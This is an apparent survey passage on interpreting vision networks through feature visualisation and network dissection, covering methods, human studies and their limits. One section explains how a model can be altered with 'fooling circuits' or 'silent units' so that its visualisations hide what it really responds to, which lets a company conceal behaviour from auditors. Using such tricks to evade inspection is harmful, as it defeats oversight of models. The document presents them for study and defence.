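Olah and colleagues place these remedies on a scale according to how strongly they restrict the image. An unrestricted image depends only on the network, but it is mostly adversarial noise. A learned prior makes the image look real, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the prior. For example, if dogs and tennis balls often appear together in photographs, a generator may add a ball to a picture of a dog even though the unit ignores balls. The strongest restriction is to use only real photographs, picking those that activate the unit.

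Every readable visualisation depends partly on choices unrelated to the unit. *Inceptionism* could produce a recognisable banana from noise only after requiring the image to have statistics similar to those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which applies the method to a model that classifies tissue samples, warns that the pictures depend on the search settings as well as the network, and advises against reading them as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides.

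### Several pictures of one unit

Even a picture free of noise can mislead, because it shows only one of the things that activate the unit. Olah and colleagues therefore optimise several images at once and reward them for differing from one another. For each image, they compute a Gram matrix G, whose entries record how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ_p a_i(x, p) a_j(x, p).

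The sum runs over all positions, so moving a texture to another part of the image barely changes G. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images m and n:

C = −Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} [vec(G_m) · vec(G_n)] / [‖vec(G_m)‖ ‖vec(G_n)‖],

where vec writes out a matrix as one long vector. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. Two images with identical textures give C = −2, because the sum counts the pair in both orders. If one image activates only one channel and the other activates only a different one, C = 0. The search maximises C together with the unit's activation.

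Unit 143 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a shows why a diversity term matters. The ordinary visualisation contained two eyes and edges that curved downwards, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and they included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

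The diversity term sometimes adds unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ, and it may divide a unit's range in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, people might want one picture of a football and another of a tennis ball, but the term doesn't require that division. The term also revealed units with no single theme, such as the unit for animal faces and car bodies.

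### Why not just look at photographs?

Photographs were needed to confirm the interpretation of the fur unit, and the ones that activate a unit most are easy to find. Erhan and colleagues had already considered using such photographs instead of building an input, but they objected that this doesn't settle how many to keep, how to work out what they have in common, or which parts of each one matter.

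*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates what causes a channel to activate from what merely accompanies the cause in the data. Suppose all the photographs that strongly activate a channel show a dog with a tennis ball. We cannot tell from these photographs whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. If only the dog matters, drawing a ball would not change the activation, so following the gradient would not add one to the image.

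When Mordvintsev and colleagues visualised the class "dumbbell", every picture included a muscular arm, perhaps because no training image showed a dumbbell without one. The pictures are evidence that the arm contributed to the network's score for "dumbbell", even though an arm isn't part of a dumbbell. The network might therefore fail to recognise a dumbbell lying on the floor.

The argument holds for the constructed image, because whatever the gradient adds tends to raise the activation. But the unit may respond to something else in ordinary photographs, which never contain many of the patterns the search can produce. Priors weaken the argument further, because they add content to the image for reasons other than raising the activation. Experiments are needed to establish how well these images predict the unit's behaviour on real ones.

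Optimisation is also more flexible than a fixed collection of photographs, because researchers can use it to find how an image would have to change to activate a second unit as well. *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models* (Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) applies this approach to pairs of features and reports dependencies that are hard to infer from responses to natural images alone.

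### Larger networks

The 2017 recipe works on GoogLeNet but not on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues applied the recipe to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. The resulting images contained far more fine detail than photographs do, and adding random transformations did not solve the problem.

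MaCo separates the magnitude (strength) of each wave in an image from its phase, which determines where its crests fall. It fixes the magnitudes at their averages over natural images and optimises only the phases. People recognise objects mainly from phase, so the optimisation can still produce shapes, but the fixed magnitudes prevent it from filling the image with fine waves.

Six other classifiers gave the intended label to 64% to 96% of the class images that Fel and colleagues made with MaCo for one transformer, compared with 25% to 61% for the 2017 recipe. MaCo images also helped people predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more, while images from the 2017 recipe did not help significantly more than showing no image. However, there is a trade-off between how natural an image looks and how strongly it activates the unit. Without random crops and noise, MaCo's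 images reached class scores more than twice as high but looked less natural. Fel and colleagues also concede that enforcing natural magnitudes may hide unnatural patterns that a network relies on.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image to produce a similar distribution of activations in earlier layers to that of reference photographs, instead of maximising a unit's activation. The references come either from a class or from the patches that most activate an inner unit. The method sorts the values in each channel and compares them rank by rank. If a channel has the values 0, 0, 1 and 5 in a reference photograph, an image with the value 3 everywhere has a mean squared error of (9 + 9 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.5, while an image with the reference values in a different order has an error of 0. This discourages the repetition common in earlier visualisations but lets objects appear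 in different positions.

Photographs of birds' beaks often contain grass, so matching their activations alone could add grass to the visualisation of a beak detector. VITAL therefore uses layer-wise relevance propagation to weight the activations by how much they contributed to the target unit. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, named the right class for 67% of VITAL's class images for a ResNet, compared with 13% of MaCo's and 69% of real photographs. Some of this gain may come from the reference photographs rather than the network. How well VITAL excludes accompanying objects depends on layer-wise relevance propagation, which shares the weaknesses of other attribution methods.

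### From one best image to a distribution

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, question whether to look for a single best image. They show that maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The penalty R is therefore an implicit assumption about which images are likely. Penalising total variation, for instance, means assuming that images are smooth.

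The most probable image can also be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet a typical sequence has about 600 heads. A maximising image can be equally unlike the images that normally activate a unit. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) saw this in a model that predicts human brain activity. The images they optimised for a face-selective brain region raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did.

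Zhou and colleagues instead draw sample images from

q(x) ∝ n(x) exp(βa(x)),

where n(x) is the probability of x among natural images and β sets how strongly to favour activation. Of all distributions with a given average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose 1% of images give an activation of 5 and the rest give 0. With β = 1, the active images gain a factor of e⁵, about 148, and make up 60% of the new distribution.

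In practice, a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, stands in for n(x), and the gradient of the activation steers each step. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model, and tuned the methods to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The diffusion method averaged 2.92 and MaCo averaged 1.92. A clear concept can still be wrong, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior favours natural-looking explanations and may miss unnatural evidence that the model uses. Their method has the same difficulty with learned priors that Olah and colleagues described, though its prior is explicit.

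### Features from sparse autoencoders

The features in that test came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, not from single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item has its own activation, which the search can maximise just as it would a unit's. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) did this for a feature of a ResNet classifier, and the noise turned into round shapes and then into golf balls. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) uses a search in Fourier coordinates, much as in 2017, to visualise such features in models of microscope images.

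In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) compared ordinary channels with sparse-autoencoder features from the same layer of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. One channel's visualisation mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Many of the autoencoder features gave clearer pictures, including human figures and roses. One feature produced strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The photographs and paintings that activated it shared no object or texture, so the diagonal composition was hard to notice without the visualisation. The researchers tuned the search on 30 channels and 30 features and judged the results by eye. The search collapsed into noise unless they started it from an image generated with the feature amplified.

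As with units, photographs can mislead about what activates these features. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) found that the patch where a feature is most active often isn't the patch that causes the activation, because a transformer mixes information across the image. One feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose to activate.

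Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much constructed images help with this problem. They strengthened or weakened a feature in a model's representation of a photograph and decoded the result into a picture. A language model used different kinds of evidence to predict which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. For features of DINOv3 on bird photographs, the language model's accuracy was 66.3% with only high-activation photographs, 68.2% with the edited pictures added, 73.0% with low-activation photographs added instead, and 74.8% with both added. On ImageNet, whose pictures are more varied, adding the edited pictures slightly lowered accuracy for DINOv3. The edits are a different technique from activation maximisation, but the comparison suggests that much of the ambiguity in photographs comes from looking only at the ones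 that activate a feature most.

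## Can a feature visualisation be trusted?

Prediction, the test that Gu and colleagues used, also makes sense for a feature visualisation: someone who has seen the picture should be better at predicting how the unit responds to new inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference between two probabilities:

utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation).

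The second term is needed because people can often guess correctly without help.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on hidden units of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images made with the 2017 recipe, some that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it as little as possible. They then saw two photographs, one from among those that activated the channel most and one from among those that activated it least, and had to pick the one that activated it more.

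The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images. Guessing would give 50%, and people did little better than that without any reference images, so the synthetic images improved accuracy by around 30 percentage points. But accuracy was 92% with strongly and weakly activating photographs instead, a condition intended as a simple baseline. With the photographs, people were also more confident and almost four seconds faster on the trials they got right.

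A second experiment, with 23 people, gave similar results. When people saw only one strongly activating reference image, their accuracy was 65% if the image was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Choosing units that Olah and colleagues had identified as easy to interpret made no significant difference either.

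The test probably favours photographs, since matching one photograph to another is easier than matching a photograph to a synthetic image. People can also pass it without knowing what activates the unit. If a unit responds to dogs, but its top photographs all show a dog with a tennis ball, someone who looks for tennis balls will usually choose correctly.

### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that optimisation separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If so, synthetic images should be especially good at helping people predict how changing a photograph will affect the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 crowdworkers.

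They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a plain square over part of it. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other it was where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Different groups saw different reference images:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
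|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthetic images | About 67% |
| Nine photographs, five photographs with four synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Much of the benefit was also available without any reference images, since always choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

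The squares were 90 pixels wide, so each covered about a sixth of a standard 224-pixel image. A synthetic image might reveal that a unit responds to a dog's eye and not its whole face, but squares this large could hardly test that. Still, the experiment found no evidence for the advantage that Olah and colleagues had claimed for optimisation over photographs.

### Larger models and less extreme photographs

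Larger networks than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014, might have more readable units, either because they represent things in a more human way or because they have enough units to give each feature its own. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

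Neither kind of scale improved accuracy. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all nine models, and slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Photographs led to higher accuracy than synthetic images in every model tested with both. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet, perhaps because the search finds fewer adversarial patterns in such a network, but photographs were still far more helpful.

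The researchers then made the test harder for two of the models. The reference images stayed the same, but the photographs to choose between came from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top. These photographs still activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of the collection. Yet accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance, and accuracy with photographs also fell sharply. People had learned something about the inputs that activate a unit most, but very little about how it responds to other inputs.

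Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model that measures how similar two images look to people. Its scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. This let them score more than 70 million units in 835 models, with photographs as the reference images. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units. The match between the automatic scores and human accuracy also suggests that people in the two-photograph test mostly match pictures by appearance, since the similarity model uses no information about the unit beyond the pictures.

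### A circuit that gives a unit the wrong picture

Averages over many units don't rule out that the picture of a particular unit is completely wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if two units can have the same picture but behave differently on the inputs that matter. They showed that such units can be built on purpose.

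Their "fooling circuit" connects six units. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D responds to doughnuts. The aim is to build a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but has a doughnut as its visualisation. Unit E is a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by a visualisation search. The other three units calculate

B = max(0, D − kE),
C = max(0, F + kE − k),
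A = B + C,

where k is a number at least as large as any activation of D or F. Take k = 100. For a photograph of a feather, E is 1, and D and F might be 1 and 8. Then B = max(0, 1 − 100) = 0 and C = max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8, so A equals F. For the random noise at the start of a search, E is 0, and D and F might be 0.3 and 0.5. Then B = 0.3 and C = max(0, 0.5 − 100) = 0, so A equals D. The gradient passes only through the doughnut unit, and each step of the search adds more doughnut.

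The classifier's task is easy because an image that starts as noise never ends up looking like a photograph. It classified 99.49% of test images correctly. It was just as accurate when Geirhos and colleagues switched off the random shifts and rotations in the search, even though this changed the pictures considerably.

Geirhos et al. (2023) added a circuit to every unit in GoogLeNet's last layer, so that each unit's visualisation showed a different class. The network's accuracy on ImageNet changed only from 69.146% to 68.744%. They could also make a visualisation show a chosen image, such as the *Mona Lisa*, by replacing the unit in the circuit that produced the visualisation with a new one whose weights were a copy of that image.

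### Silent units

A second manipulation needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that a search can often push activations far above anything that photographs produce. Geirhos and colleagues added an extra term to a unit's output y:

new output = y + max(0, g(x) + b),

where g is another filter and b is a negative bias. If g never exceeds 10 on any photograph, b = −10 keeps the extra term at zero for all of them. If the search raises g to 60, the extra term is 50 and can dominate the result. To make sure that the search reaches this range, g combines the unit's original weights with a strong unrelated pattern. As the search raises y, it also raises g until the extra term switches on, and from then on it mostly adds the unrelated pattern.

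In one layer of a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, however, some photographs activated units more than the visualisations did, so the extra terms had to switch on for a few photographs too, and accuracy fell from 63.924% to 63.784%. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the search at a moderate activation might avoid this manipulation.

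### Comparing activations layer by layer

Both manipulations require photographs and synthetic images to activate different parts of a network. Geirhos and colleagues examined whether this also happens in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made ten visualisations for each of ten classes, using units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known class. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

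To measure this, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between a layer's activations for two images. The correlation is 1 if the activations rank in the same order for both images, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the results so that photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and photographs of different classes scored 0. For example, if these averages were 0.30 and 0.20 in some layer, and visualisations had a correlation of 0.21 with photographs of their class, the visualisations would score 0.1.

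The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the network, and similarity rose only in the last third. In the first two thirds, a cat visualisation produced activations no more like those for cat photographs than photographs of flowers or pizzas did.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would fail this check by trying photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, though the visualisations may be further from ImageNet than either collection is.

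Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion goes somewhat further than the check supports. The correlation compares activations position by position, so a picture that repeats a pattern across the frame might score low even if it activates the right channels. The check also covered only class units, whereas most of the human experiments used hidden units. And a picture can help people predict a unit's response, as in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, even if its activations in the earlier layers do not resemble those of a photograph.

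Passing the check would not prove that a visualisation is right, either. Suppose that a unit responds only to grass, and every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would activate much the same units as the photographs do, so it would pass the check, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a perfect search could not guarantee reliable predictions of how a unit responds to other inputs. They treat the unit as a function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and assume that the visualisation gives the exact points where f is lowest and highest, along with its values there.

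Two simple units illustrate the problem. Each receives two pixels, x and y:

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y,
g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y.

The units f and g both have their lowest value, 0, when both pixels are black (0, 0), and their highest value, 1, when both are white (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1, and the visualisations don't show this difference.

There is always one safe guess, which is to predict a value halfway between the minimum and the maximum for every input. Its error is never more than half the range. The theorem states that for neural networks, and for several simpler classes of function, no way of reading the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. The proof uses pairs such as

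r(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and s(x) = min(1, 2x).

Both r and s have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, r is 0 and s is 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both functions consist of straight pieces and never fall as x increases, and a very small network can compute either, so knowing any of these facts about a unit does not improve the prediction.

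The results for the different classes are as follows:

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its value, even approximately? | Can the user tell whether the value is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
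| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic (never falls, or never rises, as its inputs increase) | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a multiple of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that there is no guarantee. For nearly every function in the class, another function in the class has the same visualisation, but the same method of prediction fails on it. Some weighted sums are exceptions, because the visualisation identifies them exactly. An appendix to the paper includes in this group every weighted sum with its lowest point at (0, 0), but f and g above are counterexamples, so the problem is slightly more common than the appendix states.

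The result for weighted sums also depends on the limits on the input. If the search fixes the norm of the image at 1 instead of keeping each pixel between 0 and 1, the best inputs are about (0.99, 0.11) for f and (0.11, 0.99) for g. These are proportional to the weights, as with a first-layer unit, so they distinguish f from g. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could help in this way, but deeper units are not weighted sums of pixels.

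### How much this counts against the method

The theorem does not contradict the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues found. People can be right about many units and still be wrong about other possible units that have the same pictures. The theorem's standard is also demanding, because a guarantee has to hold for every function in the class and every input, including inputs that look like noise, while users mostly care about trained networks and photographs.

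No one knows how often training produces misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but this doesn't show that networks usually learn them. The human experiments suggest that pictures of trained units are usually informative about the photographs that activate them most extremely. However, people performed near chance at the 99th percentile, as one would expect if a function's maximum reveals little about the rest of it.

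The fooling circuit and silent units are a narrower threat, because someone has to alter the model. Researchers who trained the network themselves have little reason to worry, but a regulator examining a company's model should consider the possibility, since the company might want to hide a bias that improves accuracy. An auditor who knew about the fooling circuit could search for it, but Geirhos and colleagues expect a contest like the one over adversarial examples, in which each defence leads to a new attack.

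In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues warned that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and advised combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and recommend feature visualisation for exploration but not for confirmation. For example, a researcher might use a picture to form the hypothesis that a unit responds to fur, then test it on new photographs with and without fur.

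The evidence for simply showing both kinds of image is weaker. In the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images helped no more than photographs alone. Someone could also manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. Making a silent unit's bias less negative would switch it on for the top few per cent of photographs, so the ones that activate it most would no longer reflect its usual behaviour.

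### Newer methods

Geirhos and colleagues suggest either using networks whose functions are simpler or giving up maximising activation. They found only tentative support for the idea that simpler units are easier to read. Among 84 GoogLeNet units, people were more accurate on those whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the search (rank correlation −0.36). The straightness of the whole search path was unrelated to people's accuracy.

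VITAL, a 2025 method, generates images by matching the activations of reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 gave the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's class images, compared with 29% for MaCo and 21% for the 2017 recipe. They also had 42 people take a test modelled on the earlier two-photograph experiments. For nine hidden units, accuracy was 95.2% with VITAL, 88.9% with MaCo and 87.3% with the 2017 recipe. This is the right kind of test, but it covered few units and compared VITAL only with other synthetic images. Since VITAL gets some of its information from photographs, the important question is whether its images are more helpful than those photographs.

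The distributional method of Zhou and colleagues avoids the theorem in principle. Rearranging its formula, q(x) ∝ n(x) exp(βa(x)), gives

a(x) = (1/β) log[q(x)/n(x)] + constant,

so the complete distribution q, together with the distribution n of natural images, determines how the unit responds to every natural image, up to a constant. In the two-pixel example, suppose that all inputs are equally common and β = 5. The input (1, 0) is then e⁴, or about 55, times as probable in the distribution for f as in the one for g. Enough samples would distinguish the two units, though their maxima are identical.

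In practice, people see only a few samples, and a diffusion model only approximates n(x). Zhou and colleagues argue that photographs have a sampling problem too. If researchers keep every photograph that activates a unit above some cut-off, many will be just above it, and a slightly different cut-off can make the unit appear to respond to something else.

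## Network dissection: matching units to named concepts

Network dissection also relies on photographs and a cut-off, but nobody has to guess what the photographs that activate a unit most have in common. People have already marked what each photograph shows, and software measures how well the unit's active regions match the marks. This gives the unit a name and a score between 0 and 1. Bau and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) applied it to more networks. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had paid people to describe units one by one. According to MIT News' *Peering into neural networks*, this would have cost too much for the largest networks in the new work.

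### The Broden dataset

The marked photographs come from Broden, the "broadly and densely labeled dataset", which Bau and colleagues made by merging five existing collections. It has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts of six kinds:

| Kind of concept | Number of concepts | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
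| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The concept counts for each kind add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one kind. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Software gave every pixel one of 11 common colour names. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped labels with fewer than ten examples.

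### From activations to a label

The procedure for one unit is as follows:

1. Run the network on every image x in Broden and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images, so that P(a > T) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image by interpolating between neighbouring values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches T form the active region M(x).
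4. For each concept c, compare M(x) with L_c(x), the pixels that carry the label c:

   IoU = Σ_x |M(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

5. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

IoU stands for intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The intersection and the union are each summed over the dataset before dividing, so every active pixel in an image without dogs lowers the score of a dog unit. The sums leave out images that have no labels of the same kind as c, because some Broden images lack certain kinds of label, such as textures. The procedure only runs the network forwards and needs no gradients or further training.

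Bau and colleagues call a unit that passes the cut-off a detector. To summarise a layer, they count its unique detectors, meaning the different concepts that its units match. A layer with ten units for dogs and one for lamps has 11 detectors but two unique ones.

### How lenient the cut-off is

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, trees cover 4,000, and the two regions share 200. Their union is 1,000 + 4,000 − 200 = 4,800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/4,800, or 0.042. The unit counts as a tree detector, even though 80% of its active area is not tree and it misses 95% of the tree area.

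Such a match is weak but well above chance. If the 1,000 active pixels are 0.5% of the total, there are 200,000 pixels, and trees cover 4,000 of them, or 2%. An active region placed at random would share about 20 pixels with trees and have an IoU of 0.004. A perfect score is also impossible, because the threshold fixes the size of the active region. Even if every active pixel were tree, the IoU would be only 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. For a concept that covers 10% of all pixels, the highest possible IoU is 0.05.

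*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and points out that even the best examples in the original paper have an IoU of only about 0.3. It does not consider the ceiling on scores, which partly explains why they are so low. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't make a label with an IoU of 0.042 more accurate.

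Calling a unit a "detector" also suggests more than the method establishes. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took units that Zhou and colleagues had described as object detectors and used the units' activations to classify whole images. The units had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates, and Gale and colleagues concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. These results are compatible with the 85.6% accuracy of the airplane unit in the VGG-16 scene classifier, because that test gave equal weight to images with and without airplanes. If one image in 100 shows an airplane and the unit is wrong 14% of the time on both kinds of image, it gives about 16 false alarms for every hit.

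The 0.5% threshold affects the labels too. Zhou and colleagues varied it from 0.25% to 4% and found that looser thresholds matched more units to general concepts such as colours. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a looser threshold both best matched the colour brown. The labels therefore describe a unit's strongest responses and may be wrong for its weaker ones. Similarly, feature visualisations were of little help with photographs at the 99th percentile.

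### Human ratings and the order of the layers

Bau and colleagues had people check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In the earlier study, people had looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and written a short phrase for the unit. The new check covered only the interpretable units, where other raters had agreed that the phrase fitted. Raters saw 15 images with the unit's active regions highlighted, together with either the human phrase or the automatic label, and didn't know which it was. They voted on whether it described most of the highlighted patches.

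| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour or texture | Part or object | Material or scene | Automatic labels accepted | Human labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 0 | 37% | 82% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 6 | 56% | 76% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 122 | 17 | 54% | 83% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 144 | 23 | 59% | 82% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 130 | 29 | 71% | 91% |

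The table supports the claim that units in later layers match more complex concepts. Colours and textures account for 96% of the interpretable units in the first layer and 18% in the fifth, while parts and objects rise from 4% to 67%. The change is gradual, and objects are already common in the third layer.

Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels at conv5, but a quarter of the layer's 256 units were not interpretable, so the accepted labels cover about 138 units, or just over half. At conv5, raters accepted 86% of the automatic labels for scenes and 75% of those for objects, but only 39% of those for textures, although they accepted 96% of the human labels for the same texture units.

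Human raters see only images that activate the unit strongly, so their check, unlike IoU, cannot detect that a label is too general. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to pets. It is shown six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active for the dogs and the cat. A rater shown only those three would accept "animal" as readily as "pet". The IoU, calculated here over whole pictures, is 1 for "pet" but 3/6 = 0.5 for "animal", because the three inactive pictures also show animals. Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, IoU was one of five that reliably gave lower scores to both overly general and overly specific labels.

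### Scenes, objects and network designs

Networks trained to recognise scenes have units for more kinds of object than networks trained to recognise objects. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, compared networks trained on Places, a collection of scenes, and on ImageNet, whose labels are mostly objects. They counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer:

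| Network | Training images | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Bau and colleagues suggest that scene training favours object detectors because a scene consists of several objects. A network that recognises bedrooms may benefit from a unit that detects beds. The ResNet results complicate this a little, since ImageNet training gave more detectors in total than scene training but for fewer kinds of object. Dogs were the most common match in both networks trained on ImageNet, which has many classes of dog.

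Zhou and colleagues ranked network designs by their number of unique detectors of all kinds. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper networks seem more interpretable, but acknowledged that the count may favour large networks, which have more chances to match a rare concept. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first.

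### Training without labels

Self-supervised training uses a task that needs no human labels, such as adding colour to grey photographs or predicting the sound of a video from its frames. Bau and colleagues tested versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks of this kind and found many texture detectors but few object detectors. The detectors varied with the task. The network trained to colour photographs had almost no units for colours, which its inputs lacked, while the network trained to predict sound had some units for people and cars, which make sounds.

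This result doesn't extend to all training without labels. *UniMoCo* (2021) applied network dissection to ResNet-50 networks. A network trained to match different versions of the same unlabelled photograph had more detectors than one trained on ImageNet labels in the usual way. Adding labels to the matching method increased the number of detectors further, but the number of unique detectors followed no clear trend.

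*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a different measure to compare two vision transformers with the same design. It looked for single units that ranked a picture from a broad class, such as "cat" or "bird", above a picture from outside it more than 70% of the time. The transformer trained on labels had such units for 11 of 12 classes, and DINOv2, trained without labels, had them for nine. The first network had 48 such units for cats, and DINOv2 had 26. Training on labels appears to make units more selective, but selective units can form without it.

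### Batch normalisation, width and retraining

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations during training and usually makes training faster. When Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy on scenes rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to mix concepts across units during training, though they did not test this directly. Networks with batch normalisation don't always have few detectors, since ResNet uses it too and had the most unique detectors. Retraining AlexNet from three other random starting points did not change its accuracy or number of detectors much.

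Wider layers had more detectors, up to a point. Bau and colleagues increased AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and replaced the fully connected layers after it with a simpler connection to the output. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the layer matched many more concepts. With 1,024 or 2,048 units, the number of different concepts hardly increased. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it recognise scenes. They also changed the later layers, so the extra width may not account for all of the initial gain.

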